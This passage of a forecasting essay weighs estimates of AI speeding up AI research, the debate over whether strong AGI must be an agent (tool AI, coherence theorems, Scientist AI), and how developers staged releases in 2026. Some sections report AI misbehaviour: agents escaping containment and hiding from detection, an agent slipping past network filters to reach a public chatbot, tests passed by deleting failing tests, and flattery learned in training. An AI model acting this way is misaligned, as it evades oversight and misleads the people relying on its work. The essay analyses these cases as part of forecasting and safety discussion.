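Anthropic could therefore have doubled its overall pace with a labor uplift of 3 and twice the usual experimental compute. Without the extra compute, it would have needed an uplift of 5.3. The table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so its uplift figures are minimums.

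In a later calculation, Tadepalli lets experimental compute grow in proportion to AI uplift and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. A defender of METR can answer that AI still caused the extra spending, because it made more experiments worthwhile for the company. That reply is fair as an account of the past year.

The more important point for a forecast is that computing power is harder to multiply than AI labor is. If Anthropic's total computing power follows a steady trend, the amount used for research can grow faster than that trend only by taking a larger share. A company that raises research from a quarter of its computing power to half gains the factor of 1.37 once. Doubling the share again would leave no computing power for training or customers. The acceleration Tadepalli describes would then level off, while acceleration from AI labor could keep compounding.

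Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 could reflect a shift of computing power toward experiments, but they could also reflect the large amount needed to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power. Several years of such figures would settle much of this dispute.

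### How much faster are the researchers?

Tadepalli also objects that a 7- to 12-fold labor uplift is implausible. This is easier to judge using Greenblatt's definition of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold uplift means that a company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold uplift.

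Stranger still, a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best models, according to Tadepalli's calculations. The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which removing 91% of compute slows software progress about as much as a sevenfold uplift speeds it up. Amdahl's law also implies that to make researchers 12 times as fast overall, AI would have to eliminate at least 92% of the time their work used to take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

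The polls probably reflect how much faster people feel on the tasks where AI helps most. Someone who finishes a week's analysis in a day may report a fivefold speedup and forget the days spent waiting for experiments. Code output isn't a reliable measure of the speedup either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

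In a November report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its staff a more concrete question: what would they give up to keep using the best current AI in place of the older GPT-5.2? According to Tadepalli, the survey found that the median researcher would sacrifice 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute cuts software progress to 0.7^0.45 = 0.85 of its former pace. Making up for that takes a labor uplift of

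(1/0.85)^(1/0.55) ≈ 1.3

The staffing answer also implies an uplift of about 1.3, if working twice as fast is worth having four times as many people. Tadepalli finds that this uplift would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though the true uplift is probably higher, according to the post.

The survey is a useful check on the Slack polls, but 1.3 underestimates AI's total contribution because staff compared the newest models with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had already made them 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total uplift would be about 2. OpenAI's staff may also benefit less than Anthropic's, and few people can say accurately how much computing power they would trade for a tool.

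METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a randomized experiment rather than people's impressions. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup over an older AI. The pilot used a single task with a clear score, which favors AI, and didn't include choosing what to study. Still, the result makes a total uplift as low as 1.3 hard to believe for this kind of work.

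The evidence fits an uplift of perhaps 2 to 4 across AI research as a whole better than one of 1.3 or 12. In the simple model, that range makes overall progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as before, before counting any extra experiments. On that estimate, AI is a major cause of the acceleration, and METR's 80% is possible but not the most likely figure.

Google DeepMind's recent progress is a further reason to doubt that better internal AI gives a decisive advantage. If it did, a company that started behind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models have instead caught up in public tests, although the company's reported results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. But companies can hold back their strongest models, so the gap between their internal models could be widening even as the gap between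 their released models narrows.

### From automated research to general expertise

A Superhuman AI Researcher is not strong AGI, because it could design a better training method and still be a poor lawyer or hospital manager. Lifland and colleagues expect the step from there to strong AGI to be short because improving AI in other fields is itself a research problem, and by then AI would be better at research than any team of people.

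Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect a long wait for human-level AI often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that the results will carry over to fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. AI research, like mathematics, often gives quick feedback. But a business strategy may take three years to succeed or fail, and faster AI researchers can't shorten that time.

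There may be plausible ways around the shortage of training data. A better learning algorithm could get more out of old records and a few examples, as people do when they move to a new profession. AI researchers could also build realistic simulations, or train models on the millions of tasks that customers already give them. But nobody has shown that these methods work across most professions, so how well the newest models do on tasks without clear scores is better evidence about this step than another doubling in the speed of AI research.

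The November forecast leaves very little time for the transition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027. To reach even the lowest estimate for TED-AI, 35%, they must also believe that general expertise has a 50% chance of following before that same year ends:

0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

In many cases, the arrival would come in the second half of the year, leaving six months or less to train and test the next models. If the chance of such a quick transition is 20%, the probability of TED-AI falls to 14%. A forecaster can accept everything METR found about Anthropic and still think strong AGI will probably arrive after 2027.

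### Erdil's case for a slower course

Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, set out much of his reasoning in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He argued that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion because research effort and computing power depend too closely on each other. Ten times as many AI researchers, for example, would soon run out of chips to test their ideas on.

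Greenblatt's formula may overstate how much extra labor helps when the number of chips is fixed. It implies that a thousandfold increase in labor would make software progress about 45 times as fast (1000^0.55), which seems doubtful if most important ideas need large experiments. This objection is weaker near present conditions, where an uplift of 3 makes software progress only 1.8 times as fast. AI researchers can also get more discoveries from the same chips by catching bugs before an expensive run and choosing more informative experiments. Erdil's argument is a better reason to expect the acceleration to weaken later than to think it hasn't begun.

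Erdil's other main argument, made with Matthew Barnett in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is that research takes many more skills than abstract reasoning. By the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could also do much of the other work in the economy. On this view, automated research can't be a shortcut to strong AGI, because AI would need most of strong AGI's skills before it could take over the research.

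This argument has weakened, because AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic well before it could take over most office jobs. A loop can start while people still supply the missing skills, but it is less clear whether it can finish without them. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher would differ from the intern largely in having the skills Erdil emphasized, such as deciding what is worth studying and managing a project when its goals are unclear. If AI is slow to gain those skills, it could make researchers several times as productive for years without replacing them.

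## Decide whether strong AGI would have to be an agent

The forecasts so far are about what AI will be able to do. Whether a system that capable would also have to act for itself is a separate question. People who think it would usually hold one of three views:

1. General intelligence includes pursuing goals by definition, so a system that only answers questions can't be generally intelligent.
2. Any training that makes a system general will also make it an agent, whether or not its developers intend this.
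3. Tools could be as intelligent as agents, but people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools.

The word "agent" causes confusion in this debate because it has more than one meaning. In many of the older texts, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a lasting goal. In this forecast, a software agent only has to work through many steps of a task without a person approving each one. LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Montreal, treats agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings during training is somewhat goal-directed but has few affordances.

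### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the institute, which is now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

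In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then explains that action and its likely results to a person, while the agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky thought that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software could run as one. *Tools versus agents*, an early response, illustrates the appeal with a program that is asked to prevent human suffering and might come up with both killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the program is a tool, a person chooses between these options.

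Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Programmers include a person only when the person's advice is worth the delay.

Yudkowsky also argued that a tool is harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People can't check how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the answer. Programmers could make the tool prefer plans that people understand or judge to be good, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which is already a kind of agency by the older definition. It might give a false explanation because doing so leads to a better-scoring result.

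Yudkowsky's third point was that a tool and an agent would have similar internals. Both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some grasp of what the user wants. He raised this to defend the institute's research, but it also matters for forecasting, because if the internals are so similar, anyone who has built a very capable tool has done most of the work of building an agent.

Any agent built from a model in a loop can also be turned into a tool, because a person can carry out the model's requests by hand in place of the harness. The tool version is slower but can do the same work, except where speed is part of the job, as in driving. General intelligence therefore doesn't require autonomous action by definition. The model may still have goals, since a person can carry out the steps of a plan without knowing its purpose.

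Karnofsky had expected the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power or get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories. That is a fair point about whether to fund the institute, but it doesn't rebut the prediction that people would build agents.

### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong gives another reason to think that tools would become agents. He imagines asking a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal. A good plan uses the available resources well, including the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without making it explicit, by producing an agent as a side effect or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

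Commenters objected that this argument is circular. They argued that a tool is passive and that a program doesn't acquire goals just by being able to model itself. One noted that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The objection succeeds against Armstrong's most alarming suggestion, that a tool might hide its plan because of its own preferences, since a program without preferences about the future has no reason to hide anything.

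The rest of the argument still holds, because it requires only a program that ranks plans by how well they would work. A manager might ask a chatbot for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 customer emails a day. A competent answer today would include running a language model as an agent, for the same reason that a human consultant would suggest it. The tool becomes an agent only if the manager agrees, so Armstrong's argument is better evidence that people will choose to use agents than that intelligence requires agency.

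### Coherence theorems

Some writers have tried to show mathematically that any sufficiently intelligent system will pursue goals. They rely on coherence theorems, which link consistent choices to maximizing a single quantity.

The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade up. Starting with an apple, they pay a cent for a cherry, another for a banana and a third to get the apple back. They have lost three cents, and a trader could repeat this forever. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, including the one these fruit preferences violate, chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function *u*. Proponents of the argument for agency add that a very intelligent system wouldn't let itself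 be exploited, so it must have a utility function, and a system with a utility function pursues a goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained in 2018 why the last step fails. The theorem doesn't restrict what *u* can be about. For any program, let

*u*(*h*) = 1 if the program does exactly what its code dictates throughout history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A pocket calculator maximizes this function perfectly, and so does a program that prints random letters. Karnofsky had made the same point in passing when he wrote that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, or to any set of actions. We therefore can't infer whether a system will act in the world from the fact that it has a utility function in this sense.

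In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned an earlier step. One of the four conditions, completeness, requires preferring one of any two options or being exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argued that someone who can't compare two careers can still avoid every money pump by never choosing an option worse than one they gave up. If so, a system could be safe from exploitation without maximizing anything.

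Defenders of the theorems can reply that the interesting cases involve resources people care about, such as money or time. A trading system that wastes money on circular trades will be replaced by one that doesn't. That is probably true, but the pressure comes from whoever selects the system, and it applies only to systems already pursuing goals. The theorems don't imply that a program for estimating probabilities will start trading.

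### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the debate had the wrong picture of AGI. He expected general ability to come from many services, each with a limited task, a budget and a stopping point. To design a bridge, one service would interpret the survey data, another would calculate loads, and others would estimate costs and draft the drawings. If a task needed a new service, another service would develop it. Together, these "comprehensive AI services", as Drexler called them, could do everything a general agent could, but none would have a lasting goal of its own. He accepted that people could use these services to build general agents, but thought they wouldn't need to.

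Critics replied that separate services would miss out on what they could learn from one another, and that someone would have to coordinate them. Experience since 2019 supports the first objection, because one language model now translates, writes code and drafts contracts, and broad training helped it with all three. Drexler's defenders can answer that each call to such a model is still a bounded service, because the model receives text, returns text and stops.

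The need for coordination is the more important problem for this forecast. The collection is a software agent, not a tool, if a program rather than an engineer decides which service to call next and passes the results along without approval. This is true even though each service is bounded and the collection stops when the drawings are finished. A coding agent already works like this. Drexler gave good reasons to doubt that strong AGI must be a single mind with one permanent goal, but a software agent doesn't have to be that kind of mind.

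### What language models show

Language models are the best test so far of whether generality brings agency. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and isn't rewarded for changing anything in the world. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had little other training. It was far more general than earlier systems and could translate, write simple programs and answer questions on almost any subject, but it did nothing until someone gave it text. When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* returned to the 2012 dispute in April 2023, Karnofsky's side had a good case because the most general AI systems in wide use were chatbots.

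Yet text predictors turned out to be easy to make into agents. Much of what people write records someone pursuing a goal, so a good predictor can work out what a competent engineer would type next. A harness then only has to run the command and feed the result back to the model. Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, did this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had built mainly to answer questions. Auto-GPT attracted a lot of attention, and its loop was enough to make GPT-4 an agent, but an unreliable one that often got stuck repeating itself.

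Developers closed much of that gap with further training. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes three kinds of trial-and-error learning that follow text prediction. Models learn to reason at length by working on problems with checkable answers. In agentic training, they learn to complete tasks by using software tools and interacting with people. In alignment training, they learn to behave in ways that win approval from human raters or from AI systems that predict those raters' scores.

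This history is evidence against the claim that generality requires agency. Models gained broad knowledge first, in a training stage that involved no actions, and developers added agentic training later because they wanted agents. But GPT-3 was a long way from strong AGI. The abilities closest to strong AGI, such as completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day, appeared in models that had also received agentic training. Nobody has shown that a model could gain the same abilities without it, since no leading developer has had much reason to try.

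Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks who founded LawZero, suspects that this training also produces goals nobody specified. A system that has learned by trial and error behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, and both are common themes in the human writing that models imitate. He offers these as hypotheses to explain recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. If he is right, a developer could train a model for a chat service and get goal-directed behavior anyway. The model would then be a riskier tool, but it would still need affordances to become a bot.

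### One repair, with a tool and with an agent

Suppose a dental clinic's booking program shows every appointment an hour late after the clocks change, and an engineer asks a model for help.

With a chat service, the engineer pastes in the complaint and the file that handles dates. The model replies that the program stores local times without a time zone, and it suggests a fix. The engineer makes the change and runs the tests. The calendar is now right, but the reminder emails go out at the wrong time, so the engineer pastes in the error and the model suggests a second fix. The engineer repeats this until all the tests pass.

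With an agent, the engineer gives the same complaint to a harness built around the same model. The harness opens the file, makes the first change, runs the tests and returns the error about the reminders to the model. The model outputs the second change, as it did in the chat, and the harness applies it, so the engineer sees a finished repair.

Suppose the repair takes eight rounds, and each round takes the model one minute and the engineer four. The harness does the engineer's part in seconds.

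| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| A model ten times as fast | 8 × (0.1 + 4) = 33 minutes | About 1 minute |

The agent starts out five times as fast as the tool and ends up more than thirty times as fast, because a better model doesn't speed up the engineer. Keeping a person in the loop therefore slows the work by a larger factor as models improve.

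The engineer's four minutes can be worth spending. A model can make tests pass by deleting the test that fails, and someone who makes each change by hand will probably notice. Once the engineer starts pasting in changes without reading them, that protection disappears, and the clinic in effect has an agent whose actions are carried out slowly by a person.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be very intelligent but have no goals. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities. They expected it to help human researchers, check the actions of AI agents and assist in building smarter systems safely.

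Its central part is a program called the Predictor. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes it, a statement goes in, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030," and a probability comes out, such as 0.05. Two features of its training are supposed to keep it from becoming an agent:

- **Contextualization.** Before training, a separate process sorts the data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a certain person wrote certain words, and the Predictor has to estimate whether those words are true. It therefore learns *about* human goals and lies without learning to imitate them.
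- **Consequence invariance.** No training signal may depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. LawZero's example is a footballer in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. The player can make the forecast come true, and rewards for accuracy would encourage it. The Predictor trains only on a fixed set of data, so it never gains anything by steering events.

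The Predictor also checks its own answers. If a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, surrounding software has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm is with and without releasing the answer. If the difference is too large, the software withholds the answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group possible Predictors by how well they score in training and derive

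P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and *C* to be modest because training never rewards harmful effects. The bound depends on how large *R* and *C* are, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

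Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on whether ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but this experiment doesn't test the Predictor. LawZero has obtained money and equipment faster than it has built the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), the laboratory started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, and in September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The laboratory plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' agents.

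Scientist AI is a plausible design, and it weakens the case that high intelligence must come with goals. It is much less certain whether it could reach strong AGI. Bengio and colleagues rule out training the Predictor on the results of its own actions, so it cannot learn by acting and seeing what happens. If people and machines need that kind of practice to become good at sales or management, the Predictor will fall behind systems that get it. Bengio and colleagues hope that a good enough model of the world will make up for the lack of practice, but there is no evidence yet either way.

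Even complete success wouldn't keep strong AGI out of software agents. Anyone with access to the Predictor could write a short program to repair the clinic's software:

1. Ask an ordinary language model for twenty possible next steps.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to lead to a working program.
3. Carry out the most promising step, record the result and repeat.

Bengio and colleagues don't dispute this. They answer the objection that competitors would outdo a non-agentic system by saying that outside code can supply the agency, under explicit rules that people can audit. They also state that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. Moving the goals out of the model and into code that people can read would be a real gain for safety, but it makes little difference to a forecast of whether strong AGI could run in bots.

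### Branwen's case that agents win

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case that tools would lose to agents in competition. Branwen argues that agents have two advantages. The economic one works like this:

1. By Amdahl's law, a person who has to approve each step limits how much a faster AI can speed up the whole process.
2. As the AI improves, the person causes a growing share of both the delays and the mistakes.
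3. People want results more than advice. A traveler who asks for directions wants to be at the destination.
4. Whoever removes the person therefore gains an advantage, and the advantage grows over time.

Chess supports the second step. In "advanced chess", human players use computers during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, Branwen reports, players were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. But a chess program has a clear goal and perfect information. A person who reviews a business decision may know things that nobody has told the AI, so human review will probably stay useful longer in business than it did in chess.

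The other advantage, which Branwen considers more important, is that agents would be more intelligent:

1. Some data, calculations and experiments teach a learner much more than others.
2. A system that chooses among them learns more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it gets. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.
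3. Choosing what to study or compute is a kind of action, and methods that learn to act well can learn to choose well.
4. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever actions help.

Branwen notes that the last step assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The comparison is also only between the best possible systems. A buyer has to consider the agent actually for sale, which may delete a customer's files even if it could refrain from doing so.

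A deeper problem is that Branwen uses "action" for very different things. Some of his examples happen inside a calculation, such as a network concentrating on one part of a picture. Others involve choosing training examples or running a search. A chat service can do all of these and still leave every consequential decision to its user. The argument shows convincingly that a highly intelligent system will make many choices of its own while it thinks, but it gives much less reason to expect that the system needs permission to send money or sign contracts.

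The two kinds of action are hardest to separate in experiments. An AI that has to ask a person to run each test will learn more slowly than one that controls a laboratory or a cluster of computers, and AI research consists largely of such tests. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor could design good experiments without being an agent. That may be right, but the experiments still have to be run, and a company whose AI runs them automatically will get results sooner. Companies that build AI are therefore likely to face the strongest pressure to automate.

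Branwen expects law and fear of rare disasters to slow the spread of agents without removing the pressure to adopt them. How much they slow it depends on the developers and their customers, so we can't estimate it from a general argument about tools and agents.

### Possibility, ease and pressure

Strong AGI could exist as a tool. Definitions and coherence theorems don't show that it must be an agent, and a person can stand in for the harness in almost any desk job. The argument from training is unsettled, because practice at acting may be necessary for a system to become good enough. Forecasters don't have to resolve it, because it affects only whether developers could build strong AGI *without* making it good at acting, and every leading developer is already trying to make its models good at acting.

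Turning strong AGI into an agent should be easy. By definition, the system would match skilled people at planning long projects and noticing its own mistakes, the abilities that early agents such as Auto-GPT lacked. Ordinary code can supply the rest, including the loop that calls the system repeatedly. It seems reasonable to give at least a 95% chance that the first strong AGI could work in a software agent within months of its creation. The remaining few percent allow for a system that is too slow or expensive to call hundreds of times per task, or one whose design doesn't work in such a loop for some unforeseen reason.

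There is also real pressure to use agents, but it is a weaker basis for a numerical forecast. Having a person involved slows each step, so users have a reason to remove that person, especially as models get faster. A forecaster can't infer from this when a hospital will accept the risk, or whether a developer will offer its best model to the public as an agent at all.

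## Estimate whether developers would release it in agents

Competition gives developers a reason to put their best models in agents, but a forecaster also needs to know how often they do so. Their decisions in 2026 are the best evidence available. Developers usually expanded access to a model in steps, sometimes pausing between them, and seldom had to choose between releasing it to everyone and withholding it.

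### Four stages of release

Fortune (2025) describes this practice, called staged deployment, as releasing a model in stages and evaluating it along the way. For a forecast, four stages are enough:

| Stage | Who can run the model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | OpenAI's mathematics model in October |
| Selected partners | Outsiders whom the developer approves | Gemini 4 Carbon from October 28 |
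| Paid access | Any eligible customer, on the developer's computers | Gemini 4 Carbon from November 10 |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | The strongest Chinese open models |

A model's weights are the numerical settings that training produces. During the first three stages the developer keeps the weights to itself, so it can add safeguards or switch the model off. Once it publishes them, it can't take them back.

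Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved quickly through the middle stages. Google first gave it to a small group of cybersecurity defenders, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened it to businesses, to paying developers, and to subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google was also previewing a feature that turns one prompt into a project for several AI agents, in which Carbon plans the work and faster models carry out the parts. Paying customers could therefore use Carbon in agents almost as soon as they had access to it.

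### Agents that never leave the company

A developer could run thousands of strong AGI agents on its own research without selling them. This would still count as deployment in software agents, since the forecast doesn't require the agents to be on sale.

A company might well prefer to keep the model private. Chips that serve customers can't run the company's own experiments, so a developer that expects faster research to be worth more than this year's sales has a reason to sell less. Privacy also keeps rivals from seeing what the model can do and from training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

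OpenAI did something like this with mathematics. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This is clear evidence of large-scale internal use but weaker evidence of internal agents, since a model can write a proof without acting on anything outside its own reasoning.

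There is more direct evidence for agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. When the cyber defenders were the only outsiders with access to Carbon, Google reported that its own teams had watched the model work for days on engineering problems, such as finding and fixing subtle bugs across large codebases. Strong AGI would be more useful for such work than either model, so its developer would have more reason to run it this way.

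Outsiders may not find out for months that a developer is using such a system in internal agents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use the models internally. The heads of the leading companies have now committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Until that is routine, forecasting questions about internal agents should specify what evidence would settle them, because otherwise the answer could remain "no" long after developers start using the agents.

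### Why developers release

The most obvious pressure to release it is financial. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. A company with commitments this large can delay its best product for a few months, but it would have trouble justifying to its lenders a decision never to sell that product.

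Competition discourages developers from delaying a release even briefly. When Google announced Carbon, the model led the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer that held back its best model would soon be selling a worse product than its competitors. This pressure would be weaker for a company with a long lead, which could withhold strong AGI and still have the best product on the market.

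Developers also have little control over whether customers build agents. Once a company sells access through an API, which lets other programs call the model, any customer can write a program that calls the model in a loop. To prevent this, the company would have to offer only a chat window, limit messages and block automated use. It could do so, but it would lose customers who want coding agents, and some users would find ways around the limits.

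Developers lose even that much control once they release a model's weights. The best open models come from Chinese developers and trail the leaders by some months. If that gap persists, the leading American companies could delay public access to strong AGI by withholding their models, but they couldn't prevent it. Theft or a leak could shorten the delay. Anyone who obtained the weights would still need enough chips to run them, which would rule out most individuals but not a large company or a government.

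### Why developers hold back

Fear of misuse slowed several releases in 2026 but rarely stopped one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

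Astra tested this policy. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, and the company released it two days later with stronger safeguards. A forecaster who expects developers to withhold strong AGI because it is dangerous has to explain why they would treat it differently from Astra. One possible answer is that OpenAI thought it could block most cyber abuse, whereas strong AGI would be dangerous in too many ways for any set of safeguards to cover.

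Developers can also release a model but block particular uses of it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses that their models had helped to uncover. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one. A developer could release strong AGI with similar blocks on cryptography, virology and a few other subjects, and customers could still use it for nearly everything else.

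Misalignment, or behavior the developers did not intend, has interrupted work more often. During the internal trial of its long-running model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, so it paused access and developed new tests. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

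The next interruption affected agents directly. On September 20, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent instead found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. ChatGPT and the public API kept working throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

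OpenAI kept its strongest models from working as agents by stopping tool use, while apparently still letting staff ask them questions. This is the clearest example so far of a developer choosing tool AI over agents for safety reasons. But OpenAI went back to agents after less than two weeks, with better containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

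Scarce computing power tends to lead to high prices and usage limits. Google sold Carbon only on its more expensive plans at first, capped daily use in Search, and scheduled the API price to double on December 1. An expensive model can still run in agents where the work is valuable enough to justify the price.

Liability could be a stronger deterrent if courts held developers responsible for what their agents do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that the lack of agreed standards makes courts less certain about who is liable. The proposal would have the government set hazard levels for AI models, as it does for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

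### What the law requires before release

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a license before releasing a general-purpose model. OpenAI (2026) says it is adapting its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act.

California's act applies to the largest developers but doesn't let the state veto a release. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, so the act covers agents the public never sees.

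The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission, test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it doesn't approve models in advance. It is less clear how far the act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

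Neither law forbids autonomous agents. The AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires that people be able to oversee systems used for high-risk purposes such as hiring. These provisions restrict where customers may use an agent and affect how closely someone has to watch it, but they don't prevent a developer from selling one.

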